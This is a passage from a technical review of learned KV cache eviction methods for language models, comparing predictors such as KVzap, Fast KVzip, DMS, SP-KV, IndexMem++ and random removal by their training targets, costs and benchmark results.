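The constant $b_j \ge 0$ lowers the scores of a whole head. If the exponential for the token's own key is 3, the sink terms add up to 6 and $b_j$ is 1, that query head contributes 3/10 = 0.3. The result always lies between 0 and 1, like an attention weight. The sink keys represent entries that receive a head's attention when no other entry is relevant, so a token gets a high score only if its own exponential is large compared with the sink terms.

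Fast KVzip learns to predict the original KVzip score, without the value term or the logarithm. Its loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats the score as a probability. Predicting a tenth of the true score adds about 60 times as much loss when the true score is 0.5 as when it is 0.01, whereas the two errors are equally bad on KVzap's log scale. Fast KVzip's training therefore concentrates on the entries the model attends to heavily, while KVzap's gives equal weight to ordering the low-scoring entries correctly.

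Kim, Han and Yun used one million tokens of educational web text (FineWeb-Edu), half in sequences of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens and half in sequences of 100,000. Training the predictor for Qwen3-8B took 0.59 hours on one H100 GPU.

They trained the same network on three versions of the target, which was each entry's highest attention weight, recorded while the model repeated the context, predicted the next token of ordinary text, or answered questions. They tested the resulting predictors with Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD and on an SCBench task of looking up values by their keys. The predictor trained on repetition did clearly best. Next-token prediction produced dense attention with little contrast between entries. Question answering produced sparse attention tied to the particular question, which left no signal about entries that another question would need.

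This is evidence that what the predictor learns depends heavily on the stand-in task, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "intrinsic property". The same kind of network, given the same hidden states, produces three different answers about what is important. Repetition does best partly because it covers everything, and it especially suits the lookup task, where the answer is a string copied from the context.

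Hidden states again did better than keys as input. Keys did better with their position rotation removed, so position information from the original text apparently hurts prediction. Kim, Han and Yun also handle recency with a window instead, of 4,000 tokens in prefill and 128 in decoding. But they found similar accuracy for every window from none to 8,000 tokens, whereas KVzap's accuracy fell by 34 points. One likely reason is that completing a line of code depends on the lines just before it, while the answers to most benchmark questions are far back in the text.

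With Qwen2.5-7B, on the 12 datasets previously used to test KVzip, the predictor performed as well as KVzip and as well as the full cache with 60% to 70% of the entries removed. Results were similar with Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B.

On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B solved 72.7% of the problems, averaged over 16 runs, when the predictor kept 4,096 entries per head. Kim, Han and Yun describe this as near-lossless. With the same budget, the model solved 63.7% using SnapKV and 60.0% using R-KV. Halving the budget lowered the predictor's result to 63.1%. A second predictor, trained only on mathematical text, did no better on these mathematics problems, with 70.6% at 4,096 entries and 53.3% at 2,048. This suggests that predictors don't mainly learn patterns specific to their training text. With fewer than 2,048 entries, results with both predictors fall far below those with the full cache.

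### How much network the prediction needs

On the input, the papers agree. They differ on the network:

| | KVzap | Fast KVzip |
|---|---|---|
| Networks compared | linear, MLP | linear, MLP, sink attention |
| Best fit or accuracy | MLP in fit; MLP on Qwen models, linear on Llama in accuracy | sink attention, mainly on retrieval |
| Target | log KVzip+ score | KVzip score |
| Length of training texts | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 10,000 to 100,000 tokens |
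| Eviction rule | fixed threshold | fixed fraction or budget |
| Always kept | last 128 tokens | last 4,000 in prefill, last 128 in decoding |

In the Fast KVzip comparison, the MLP and the smaller linear network both performed about as well as the sink-attention network on question answering but worse on retrieval. The MLP had as many parameters as the sink-attention network. Neither paper tested the other's design with the other's loss and training texts.

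*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a third comparison, with predictors trained on the model's own output instead of reconstruction scores. The tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on RULER at 8,000 tokens with three-quarters of the cache removed. The MLP averaged 67.6 and a network in the style of Fast KVzip averaged 67.3, a difference about as large as that between two training runs of the same network. A linear predictor scored 53.5, about 14 points lower.

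The sink-attention design therefore looks optional and the nonlinearity useful, at least under that training method. The linear version's success on Llama remains a model-specific exception. Jégou and Jeblick found that the linear version degraded sharply on the Qwen models when a large fraction of the cache entries was removed.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a predictor does better with direct access to earlier tokens. A token might be dispensable because an earlier one already holds its content, and a network that receives only one vector would have to infer this. They added three kinds of memory to the MLP: a filter over the previous eight tokens, a recurrent state that summarises all of them, and attention over the whole prefix. The average changed by −0.8, +1.2 and −1.0 points respectively, although the networks had up to three times as many parameters. Each version trained for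 only 100 steps, which may be too few for the larger ones. If the result holds, it supports the central claim better than anything in the two predictor papers, because it suggests that the hidden state already contains whatever earlier tokens can contribute to the decision.

### What the predictors cost

Predicting the scores takes little computation. Jégou and Jeblick calculate that the MLP adds at most 1.1% to the work of a layer's matrix multiplications, and the linear version 0.02%. They expect the real share to be lower for long texts because their count leaves out the computation of attention itself. They did not measure running time.

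Lin and colleagues timed KVzap's MLP and Fast KVzip on Qwen3-8B with a context of 128,000 tokens, removing half the cache. Including the time to compact the cache, the MLP added 0.34 seconds to a prefill of about 36 seconds, and Fast KVzip added 1.08 seconds. Lin and colleagues also report that KVzip added 77 seconds.

Operation counts understate how much a predictor slows decoding. Kim, Han and Yun found that running theirs at every step slowed generation by 30% to 60%, because the repeated function calls and data transfers take time even when they involve little arithmetic. They instead store the hidden states of 128 tokens and score them together, which reduces the overhead to about 1%.

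They also measured the time that eviction saves. On an SCBench lookup task with contexts of about 170,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B took 22.5 seconds per example with the full cache, 68.2 seconds with KVzip, and 13.1 seconds with Fast KVzip at a fraction of 0.7. Accuracy was 68.2% with the full cache, 65.0% with KVzip, and 65.4% with Fast KVzip. At a fraction of 0.5, Fast KVzip scored 71.6%, higher than the full cache.

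Fast KVzip speeds up prefill by reading the context in chunks of 16,000 tokens and evicting entries after each one, so later chunks attend to a smaller cache. This is a harder test than KVzap's, where every prompt token attends to the complete cache before any eviction. The loss of 2.8 points at 0.7 therefore includes any harm from processing later chunks without the evicted entries.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed budget

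KVzap evicts entries that score below a threshold, so the fraction removed depends on the text. KVzip and Fast KVzip fix the fraction, or the number of entries, in advance and evict the lowest-scoring entries until they reach it.

If 20% of a repetitive prompt's entries and 45% of a dense prompt's entries score above a threshold, thresholding keeps those entries. A uniform budget of 30% would evict a third of the dense prompt's above-threshold entries and keep some of the repetitive prompt's below-threshold entries. Jégou and Jeblick found that the fraction removed varied by up to 20% between prompts at the same threshold, and that thresholding was more accurate than selecting a fixed share per head or per layer.

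With a threshold, you can't know in advance how much memory a request will need. The threshold also has to suit the model. KVzip+ scores are much lower in Llama-3.1-8B than in the Qwen models, so Llama's threshold is −7. During decoding, a threshold slows the growth of the cache but doesn't stop it. If 75% of entries are evicted, a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens still leaves about 5,000 entries per head, and a trace twice as long leaves twice as many.

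NVIDIA's *kvpress*, an open-source library of eviction methods, keeps the two eviction rules, a threshold and a fixed budget, separate from the scores. It pairs KVzap with a threshold by default, but Lin and colleagues ran KVzap with a fixed budget for their timings. Using a single threshold for all heads makes sense only because the reconstruction scores share one scale. Gu and colleagues point out that gates trained without reconstruction targets do not necessarily share a scale.

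### How easily the predictors identify unused entries

Jégou and Jeblick conclude that unused KV pairs "can be easily identified from hidden states". This is fair in terms of compute, since a single matrix per layer achieves most of the performance. It is less clear that the networks identify the same entries as KVzip+, or that those entries are unused.

If the real and predicted log scores within a head follow a joint normal distribution, an $R^2$ of 0.71 means that the top quarters of entries by real and by predicted score would overlap by about 71%, against 25% for two random quarters. The predictor would then evict nearly three in ten of the entries that its target would keep, yet accuracy on RULER barely changes. As with EchoPress, many of these entries must be interchangeable with others or irrelevant to the questions.

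Some of the unexplained part may be impossible for any network of this kind to predict. If a report names a witness on page 1 and again on page 2, the model can take the name from either place when it repeats the text. The score of the first mention therefore depends on the second, which the model had not yet read when it computed the first mention's hidden state. Gu and colleagues' result with added memory is consistent with this, since more access to the past did not help.

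On RULER with Llama-3.1-8B, the linear model outperformed the KVzip+ scores it was trained to imitate, although it fitted them less well than the MLP did. This is some evidence against the idea that KVzip+ measures true importance. Jégou and Jeblick call the result surprising and offer no explanation. The linear model may do better because prediction averages out accidents in the scores. For example, KVzip+ may give a surname a low score because the model could guess it while repeating the text. The predictor instead gives the surname the score that such tokens usually get, which may better reflect what later questions will need. The difference may also come from the eviction rule, because KVzap used a threshold and KVzip+ a fixed fraction. Running both with the same rule would separate the two explanations.

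Another concern, which Jégou and Jeblick acknowledge, is that they trained their predictor only on prompts of up to 1,250 tokens. It still worked on RULER at 16,000 tokens. But Kim, Han and Yun found that adding sequences of 100,000 tokens to the training data improved their predictor, which suggests that training length matters for the longest inputs.

The most serious problem is the gap between the reconstruction score and future use. Gu and colleagues argue that even predicting the score exactly would not close this gap, because the score measures how much the model reads an entry while copying, whereas eviction depends on how much worse later predictions become without that entry, given the entries that remain. For example, two entries with the same content can both score highly, and a predictor trained on those scores would keep both.

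*ForesightKV* (2026) instead targets the attention that entries receive from the queries the model later produces. This target is closer to actual use, but it covers only the continuation the model happened to generate. It also still measures attention, so it cannot directly distinguish a duplicate entry from one that holds the only copy of some information.

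## Training the selection on the model's own predictions

Eviction should preserve the model's output, which reconstruction scores and future attention only approximate. A predictor can also learn from that output directly. Training hides or weakens the entries that the predictor rejects, measures how much worse the model's predictions become, and adjusts the predictor to reduce the damage. *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (Moschella, Manduchi and Sener, 2026) also trains a policy, but rewards it for keeping the entries that later tokens attend to rather than for preserving the output.

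Evicting an entry is a yes-or-no choice, so a small change in its score usually changes no decision, and gradient descent gets no signal about which way to move the score. Dynamic Memory Sparsification, SP-KV and IndexMem++ avoid this problem by using a number between 0 and 1 during training and a yes-or-no decision when the finished model runs. The first two also retrain the language model, while IndexMem++ leaves it frozen, so its results apply more directly to unmodified models.

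### Distillation with a sparsity penalty

Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, built Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS) so that reasoning models could generate more text in the same memory. For each KV head, DMS calculates a score $s = h \cdot w + b$ from a token's hidden state $h$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned. During training, it turns the score into a partial eviction decision $\alpha$ with a function called the Gumbel-sigmoid:

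$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s + \log u - \log(1-u)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The randomness works like a weighted coin flip, since $\alpha$ lands above one half with probability $\sigma(s)$. A low temperature $\tau$ pushes it close to 0 or 1.

Suppose $s = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. A draw of $u = 0.5$ adds no noise and gives $\alpha = \sigma(10)$, almost exactly 1, so the entry is dropped. A draw of $u = 0.2$ adds −1.39 and gives $\alpha = \sigma(-3.9) \approx 0.02$, so the entry stays. Over many draws, the entry is dropped 73% of the time. Although $\alpha$ is usually close to 0 or 1, it still changes smoothly with $s$, so gradient descent can be used to train $s$.

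DMS converts $\alpha$ into a penalty on the entry's attention score, which is zero when $\alpha = 0$ and minus infinity when $\alpha = 1$. The penalty takes effect only after a delay, normally 256 tokens, during which later tokens can still read the entry. Training starts with $b = -5$, so DMS initially evicts fewer than 1% of entries.

Two losses then guide the training. The first, distillation, trains the retrained model to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. The second is a sparsity penalty that applies whenever the average $\alpha$ is below a target. With a target of 0.6, an average of 0.5 is penalized but 0.7 is not. The target rises during training to a removed fraction of 0.75 after 300 steps or 0.875 after 700. The target applies to the whole model, so individual heads can keep more or less.

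Łańcucki and colleagues applied DMS to three Qwen 2.5 models that had been trained to reason on the output of DeepSeek R1. Each cell gives the accuracy with the full cache, then at a fraction of 0.75, and then at 0.875 where tested.

| Benchmark | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0, 30.0, 23.3 | 53.3, 53.3, 50.0 | 70.0, 73.3 |
| MATH500 | 84.8, 84.0, 80.0 | 94.0, 92.8, 93.0 | 94.8, 94.6 |
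| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.5, 36.9, 31.3 | 51.5, 48.5, 46.5 | 63.1, 63.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.3, 17.0, 16.1 | 35.9, 34.4, 33.4 | 57.0, 54.8 |

The average loss is 0.4 points when the models are trained to evict 75% of cache entries and, for the two smaller models, 3.7 points when the target is 87.5%. The 7B model evicted less than its target early in a text and more than its target beyond 10,000 tokens.

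Łańcucki and colleagues retrained Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 4,096 tokens with a target of 0.75. At 4,000 tokens, the retrained model found a hidden needle 96.8% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the original. At 8,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 12.2%, while the original scored 97.2% and a model retrained with a target of 0.5 scored 99.4%. On variable tracking at 8,000 tokens, however, the model with a target of 0.75 beat the original by 57.2% to 41.2%. A selection rule learned at one length can therefore fail at twice that length on one task and help on another.

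The delay before eviction was essential. Łańcucki and colleagues also trained versions that decided whether to keep an entry only when it left the window, and the accuracy of these versions on school mathematics problems deteriorated quickly at every window size tested. They think the delay gives the model time to extract information from an entry before losing it. If so, later tokens copy the entry's content into their own hidden states, and the entry becomes redundant partly because the model has learned to copy its content. But the versions without a delay also based the decision on the hidden state of the token that had just arrived, which may contain little about the token leaving the window.

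### Joint training on next-token loss alone

Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues (2026) dropped the sparsity penalty in *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention*. In SP-KV, their method from Meta, a small two-layer network uses each token's hidden state to assign its entry in every KV head a utility $u$ between 0 and 1. The most recent 128 tokens are always available. For older entries, training adds $\log u$ to the attention score before the softmax, so a utility of 1 changes nothing and a utility of 0.5 halves the entry's weight relative to the others. After training, the model deletes older entries whose utility is below a threshold, normally 0.5.

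To isolate the effect of SP-KV, Szilvasy and colleagues trained each model with ordinary attention for seven-eighths of its training and then made two copies. One copy continued with ordinary attention and the other switched to SP-KV, and both used the same data and the same amount of computation. In the SP-KV copy, the gates started almost fully open, at a utility of about 0.993, and the model and predictor trained together on next-token loss. For the last quarter of the SP-KV phase, they froze the predictor and made its decisions binary, so that the model learned to work with entries missing. For the largest model (8.1 billion parameters), the SP-KV phase covered about 140 billion tokens.

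Although nothing in the loss rewarded sparsity, most of the gates closed. The 8.1B model kept 29.6% of older entries on validation text, and its next-token loss was nearly identical to that of the copy with ordinary attention. It also did about as well on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ordinary attention | SP-KV | Relative change | Older entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 short-context tasks | 54.8 | 54.6 | −0.2% | 33.7% |
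| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 84.2 | 84.0 | −0.2% | 18.8% |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.3 | 78.6 | −0.9% | 17.5% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 75.0 | 74.8 | −0.3% | 17.0% |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 63.5 | 61.0 | −3.9% | 17.5% |

The percentages are relative, so the 3.9% drop is 2.5 points. At 32,000 tokens, the model still found a single needle every time with only 5.2% of older entries, but it did worse when it had to retrieve several needles at once (76.3 to 65.6) or pick one out of many similar ones (35.4 to 29.4). Szilvasy and colleagues suspect that the model had seen too few texts of that length, the maximum in training. To check, they trained both copies again with about 1.7% RULER-style synthetic text in the training data. Both improved greatly, and the gap at 32,000 tokens shrank from 3.9% to 0.5%. This supports their explanation, although both copies had now trained on text similar to the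 test.

It is tempting to read 29.6% as the share of the cache that the model needs. But the share depends heavily on how the training is set up, as these ablations on a model with 1.05 billion parameters show:

| Variant | Older entries kept | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 100% | 2.299 |
| Reference SP-KV run | 25.4% | 2.314 |
| Predictor learns as fast as the model, not 5 times as fast | 37.8% | 2.311 |
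| Predictor learns a tenth as fast as the model | 82.7% | 2.302 |
| Gates start even further open | 42.4% | 2.311 |
| Window of 8 tokens, not 128 | 47.8% | 2.332 |

No variant had a lower loss than ordinary attention, so it is puzzling that the gates closed at all. They may have closed because closing a gate is easier than reopening it. The training signal for a gate is proportional to the attention its entry receives, so an almost closed gate gets almost no signal to reopen, and the rest of the model adapts to the missing entry. Whatever the cause, the share of entries kept depends partly on the training schedule.

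In another ablation, Szilvasy and colleagues froze a trained model with ordinary attention and trained only the predictor, again on next-token loss. After about 10,000 steps, 81.8% of the gates were still open. They take this as evidence that the model must adapt together with the gates. Gu and colleagues give a different explanation involving the softmax.

### Why a frozen model's gate learns nothing

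A gate $g_j$ inside the softmax multiplies an entry's attention weight $a_j$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j\, g_j}{\sum_m a_m\, g_m}.$$

IndexMem++, the method of Gu and colleagues, applies its gates inside the softmax so that the remaining weights still sum to 1 when a gate closes. If three entries have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, closing the third gate gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0, as if the third entry had never been in the cache. A gate applied after the softmax would give 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which sum to only 0.9.

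Now suppose all three gates are 0.2. Multiplying the attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 by the gates gives 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and dividing these by their sum, 0.2, restores the original weights. Any constant cancels this way, so a gate that gives every entry the same score reproduces the full cache exactly. For a frozen model, this is close to the best possible result, because the model's parameters were fitted to full attention. Gradient descent on next-token loss therefore finds an almost constant gate. The loss falls throughout training, but the scores are nearly tied, so keeping the top-scoring quarter of the cache amounts to keeping an arbitrary quarter.

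SP-KV's frozen ablation has a similar problem. Its most recent tokens have no gate, so a constant of 0.2 on older entries would not cancel, but a constant of 1 still reproduces the full cache, and the gates started at 0.993. The 81.8% of gates that stayed open are therefore little evidence of how many entries a frozen model needs. They stayed open mainly because the loss did not penalize open gates.

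### Making the entries compete

Gu and colleagues tested several remedies in the same pilot setting they used to compare predictor networks, using Qwen3-0.6B with three-quarters of the cache removed. They kept the model frozen in these runs.

| Gate training | RULER average |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss, all entries gated | 4.33 |
| + some entries always open, and a fixed total for the rest | 44.86 |
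| + distillation from the full cache | 58.86 |
| + a separate budget for each head | 67.60 |
| Full cache | 70.01 |

The first remedy puts the constant solution out of reach. The attention sinks and the local window keep a gate of exactly 1, while all other entries share a fixed total $\beta$:

$$g_j = \beta\,\frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(s_\ell)},$$

where the sum runs over the entries that can be evicted. In the pilot, $\beta$ was 256 for about 8,000 such entries, so the average gate was about 0.03. Reproducing the full cache would require a gate of 1 for every entry, which the fixed total rules out. An entry can gain only at the expense of others. If four entries share a total of 1 and have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets 0.71 and the others 0.10 each.

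Both parts of this remedy are necessary. If no entry is exempt, fixing the total multiplies every gate by the same factor, which cancels again. With all the other remedies in place, removing the exemption lowered the average from 67.60 to 4.72.

The second remedy is distillation, which trains the gated model to match the predictions of the same model with the full cache. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 0.20 with the full cache and 0.15 with the gated cache. With next-token loss, the gradient on that token's output score is 0.15 − 1 = −0.85. Gating causes only −0.05 of this. The other −0.80 is error that the frozen model makes even with the full cache, so the gate can't correct it, but it makes up most of the gate's training signal. With distillation, the gradient is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, which is only the part caused by gating.

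The third remedy distributes the budget among heads. Adding a constant to all of one head's scores changes neither its gates nor the ranking of its entries, so training does not make scores comparable across heads. Gu and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank entries within a head. They give each head enough entries to retain the same share of attention from the prompt's last query. Assigning these budgets to the wrong heads gave 57.14, below the 58.86 from an equal split.

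These budgets come from measured attention, not hidden states, so the 8.7 points they add are not evidence that hidden states identify the unused entries. A fixed table of budgets, averaged over other texts, recovered 3.5 of those points without using the current text's attention.

IndexMem++ lets an entry's score decline with age, but removing this decline raised the average to 69.27, only 0.7 points below the full cache. The improvement is probably real, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.28 points apart. A score that depends only on the hidden state and is fixed when the token arrives therefore ranked entries at least as well. Gu and colleagues keep the decline because they consider it more stable.

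The pilot provides little evidence about harder tasks because the model is so small. Qwen3-0.6B scores almost zero on finding the most common words in a list, regardless of what the gate does.

### Larger models and near-identical records

Gu and colleagues then trained gates for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on long documents, again with the models frozen. The final version also replaces a few of the kept entries with averages of evicted ones, which had little effect on RULER scores. Each cell gives the results with the full cache, with half of it removed, and with three-quarters removed.

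| Model and length | RULER average | Many near-identical records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens | 92.4, 91.8, 83.9 | 99.8, 99.4, 60.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 16,000 tokens | 91.6, 89.2, 76.6 | 98.8, 85.2, 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 tokens | 93.9, 93.8, 90.1 | 99.6, 99.2, 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16,000 tokens | 93.0, 90.9, 80.9 | 99.6, 79.4, 22.4 |

The last column shows the RULER task in which the needle has the same format as every other record in the text. An 8,000-token text contains 125 other records, and the question could be about any of them. With Qwen3-8B, removing half the cache did almost no harm, but removing three-quarters lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 73.0. When the text was twice as long, accuracy with three-quarters removed was only 22.4. On the three single-needle tasks, the same gate scored between 96 and 100. On 15 LongBench tasks, excluding TREC, removing three-quarters of the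 cache lowered the average from 47.4 to 46.0.

On RULER, training on the model's predictions doesn't seem to beat training on reconstruction scores, even though it targets the right quantity. At 16,000 tokens with three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's cache removed, selection trained on predictions scored 80.9, while Wesch and colleagues measured 92.6 for KVzip. KVzap scored 92.8 with slightly less removed. A fall from 99.6 to 22.4 on one of 13 tasks lowers the average by 5.9 points, so KVzip and KVzap must have kept most of their accuracy on the near-identical records.

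The comparison is not fair because KVzip and KVzap let every prompt token read the complete cache before eviction, whereas IndexMem++ restricts each prompt token to the entries that its gate would have kept by then. Its lower scores therefore include any accuracy lost during prefill. Gu and colleagues did not run either method on RULER, and they do not claim that their gate is more accurate at the same budget.

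The training text is probably another part of the explanation. A gate trained by distillation gets a signal to keep an entry only if the rest of the document depends on it. Few documents contain a long list of random records and then ask for one of them, so a gate trained on ordinary text can learn to discard such records. Reconstruction covers these cases because the model must repeat the whole context, including every record.

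Gu and colleagues also checked whether the gate keeps what a model will need later. They used 25 recorded sessions in which an AI agent works on software problems. In 17 of them, the agent later applied a total of 39 facts from the original problem description. The gate's cache still contained all 39, whereas a cache of the most recent entries had lost 37. But they counted a fact as present if each of its tokens survived in at least one head of any layer. Since 99.9% of token positions met that condition, almost any cache that kept different entries in different heads would have passed.

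A more informative test measured the next-token loss on the agent's next 256 tokens in eight of these sessions, after 8,000 tokens of context. The loss was 1.07 with the full cache, 1.22 with the gate and 1.55 with only the most recent entries, so the gate was clearly better than keeping recent entries but still worse than the full cache.

### How much the hidden state contains

As the previous section described, access to preceding tokens changed the pilot's average by at most 1.2 points. This result is fairly convincing because each added branch started at zero, so every version began as the plain MLP and could move away from it only through training.

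The scorer with a recurrent summary of earlier tokens gained the most, about four times the difference between two random seeds, so the preceding tokens may add a little. But it was also the largest scorer, and the test can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of the summary.

SP-KV always keeps the most recent 128 entries in the cache, so its predictor could use some of the text that follows an entry to decide whether to keep it. Szilvasy and colleagues tested this by giving the predictor 32 tokens on either side of each entry. In the 1.05B model, the loss stayed almost the same (2.313 compared with 2.314), but the share of entries kept rose from 25.4% to 45.3%. Looking 32 tokens ahead did not help, though it would not reveal a repetition several pages later that could make the first mention dispensable.

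The linear scorer's 14-point deficit in the pilot seems to be specific to frozen models. DMS decides with a linear function of the hidden state, and in SP-KV's ablations a linear predictor had about the same loss as the MLP (2.312) while keeping 33.3% of older entries. When the model is trained too, its hidden states can change so that a linear function is enough to make the decision. A frozen model's hidden states may contain the same information in a form that only a nonlinear network can extract.

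### Whether training the model helps

Szilvasy and colleagues found that the gates barely closed unless the model trained with them. Gu and colleagues found the opposite effect on accuracy. In their pilot, they let the attention matrices and normalisation layers train together with the gate:

| What trained | Loss | Training tokens | Three-quarters removed | Full cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate only | distillation | 7 million | 67.60 | 70.01 |
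| Gate and model | distillation | 7 million | 62.83 | 71.65 |
| Gate and model | next-token | 7 million | 60.45 | 69.07 |
| Gate and model | next-token | 79 million | 59.68 | 69.26 |
| Gate and model | next-token | 197 million | 57.42 | 69.24 |

The model's full-cache score hardly changed or even rose, so the model was undamaged. Gu and colleagues conclude that its hidden states shifted and the gate no longer matched them.

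Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of loss. With next-token loss, which SP-KV uses, the two papers agree that training the model along with the gate beats training the gate on a frozen model. In the same pilot, the frozen-model gate scored 51.50 with this loss, 9 points below co-training. Distillation on a frozen model scored higher than either, but Szilvasy and colleagues did not try it.

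Scale could explain much of the rest. SP-KV's joint training used 20 tokens per parameter, while the longest run by Gu and colleagues used about a third of a token per parameter. In the 8.1B model, the gates took about 12,000 steps to settle. The gate and the model may disrupt each other early in joint training. However, the pilot results got worse with more tokens, so this explanation holds only if that trend eventually reverses.

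DMS is evidence that scale is not the whole explanation. According to Szilvasy and colleagues, its 7B version trained on about a fiftieth as many tokens as SP-KV, or roughly 0.4 tokens per parameter, and kept most of its accuracy. Both DMS and SP-KV use decisions that are nearly or fully binary during training, so the model trains with entries missing. The pilot's gates stayed soft, so the model could learn to rely on weakened entries that eviction then deleted. Szilvasy and colleagues' ablations suggest that this matters at least a little. The 1.05B model's loss was 2.305 with soft gates throughout and 2.300 with a final binary phase, though the second version also kept slightly more entries. A direct test would add a binary phase to the pilot's joint training and run it for several thousand steps.

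### What co-training reveals about existing models

Results from frozen models are the relevant evidence on whether existing models underuse their cache. When Gu and colleagues removed half of Qwen3-8B's cache at 8,000 tokens, the RULER average fell by less than 0.1 points. The model itself had not changed, so the removed entries were dispensable for those tasks. DMS and SP-KV support the claim that a modest amount of further training produces a model of similar ability that needs far fewer entries, but the original model may have depended on many of the entries that the new one does without.

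Szilvasy and colleagues measured next-token loss on long texts while evicting entries after every 16 tokens, which is harsher than evicting once after the prompt. With a frozen Llama-3.1-8B, KVzap raised the loss by 1.23% when it kept the attention sinks and 20% of older entries, and keeping a random 20% raised it by 4.09%. SP-KV kept 11.4% and raised the loss by 0.46%. Each increase is relative to the same model with its full cache, but the models and their training data differ, so the gap between KVzap and SP-KV is only a rough estimate of what adaptation contributes.

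Even in a model that has adapted, the entries that the gate evicts can still hold information the model could use. In the pilot's jointly trained models, restoring the full cache raised the RULER average by 9 to 12 points.

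## Random removal as a control in long reasoning traces

A model can stay accurate after deletion even if the score used to choose the entries is uninformative, because the cache may hold so many dispensable entries that any selection would work. The control is to delete the same number of entries at random. If random deletion preserves as much accuracy, the score is no better than chance at identifying dispensable entries, even if many entries can be deleted.

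On ordinary long texts, Szilvasy and colleagues found that keeping a random fifth of the older entries raised the next-token loss more than three times as much as keeping the fifth chosen by KVzap. The result could differ for reasoning traces, because the prompt is short and the model writes nearly all of the cached text itself.

### Keeping the prompt and deleting the rest at random

Random Attention, the method of Wang and colleagues, never evicts the prompt. Every 64 tokens, each KV head assigns a random number to each of the rest of its entries, except the 64 most recent, and keeps those with the highest numbers until its budget is full. Each head draws its own numbers, so different heads keep different tokens.

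Random removal ignores content but still favours recent tokens, because older entries have gone through more rounds of removal. If we ignore the few entries that the prompt takes up, an entry's probability of surviving one round at a budget of 1,024 is 1,024/1,088, or about 0.94. The probability that a given head still holds the entry is 0.40 after 15 rounds and 0.03 after 57.

Wang and colleagues compared this policy with four rules that need no training. SnapKV and R-KV appeared in earlier sections. VaSE keeps the entries whose values have the widest range, then fills the remaining places by random sampling weighted by attention. TriAttention predicts the attention a key will receive from statistics that its developers collect for each head in advance. The researchers tested four reasoning models on six tasks in mathematics, science and programming, with budgets that remove about 75% of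 a typical trace, or 67% on the programming task. The table gives each method's average accuracy in percent, recalculated from the scores for each task with the two years of AIME problems pooled.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 68.2 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.3 |
| Random Attention | 63.9 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| TriAttention | 63.6 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
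| VaSE | 59.7 | 53.2 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| R-KV | 57.4 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| SnapKV | 47.8 | 48.9 | 57.3 | 57.8 |

Wang and colleagues' main comparison tests Random Attention against a scored rule in 60 pairings, covering every model except Qwen3-14B. Random Attention was significantly better in 31 pairings and significantly worse in one, where TriAttention led by 2.8 points on programming problems with Qwen3-32B. In the 20 pairings for Qwen3-14B, a scored rule was significantly better in three. Wang and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so a few of the significant results in either direction could be due to chance.

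Random deletion still lowers accuracy. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B scored 87.4% with Random Attention and 93.9% with the full cache. Phi-4-reasoning lost only 1.2 points on the same problems, but its full-cache traces average 2,700 tokens, compared with 5,300 for Qwen3-4B. With the same budget of 1,024 entries, Random Attention therefore removes about 62% of a Phi trace and 81% of a Qwen trace.

The model also generates longer outputs when entries are missing. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B generated 7,100 tokens per problem with Random Attention and 14,200 with SnapKV. *AbridgeKV* (2026), which trains a model to store its reasoning in the cache entries of special pause tokens, reports a similar effect for R-KV, whose outputs were 40% to 69% longer than with the full cache. Accuracy alone therefore understates the damage, since a model may make up for lost entries by repeating earlier steps.

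### How much of the difference comes from the prompt

SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE do not protect the whole prompt, so the 31 wins combine the effect of protecting the prompt with the effect of choosing which other tokens to evict. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues gave every method the same rule of never evicting the prompt. They also removed that rule from Random Attention and from a recency window, which keeps only the latest tokens.

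| Method | MATH500, Qwen3-4B: prompt unprotected | Protected | GPQA Diamond, Phi-4-reasoning: prompt unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| Recency window | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random Attention | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

When the question is not protected from eviction, Random Attention's accuracy on MATH500 falls from 87.4% to 45.9%. This follows from the survival probability, because an average trace goes through about 65 rounds of eviction, after which a head would hold only about 2% of the question. The question is also the only part of the text that the model did not write, and the model may never repeat it. Protecting it takes little cache space, since a MATH500 prompt has only about 90 tokens.

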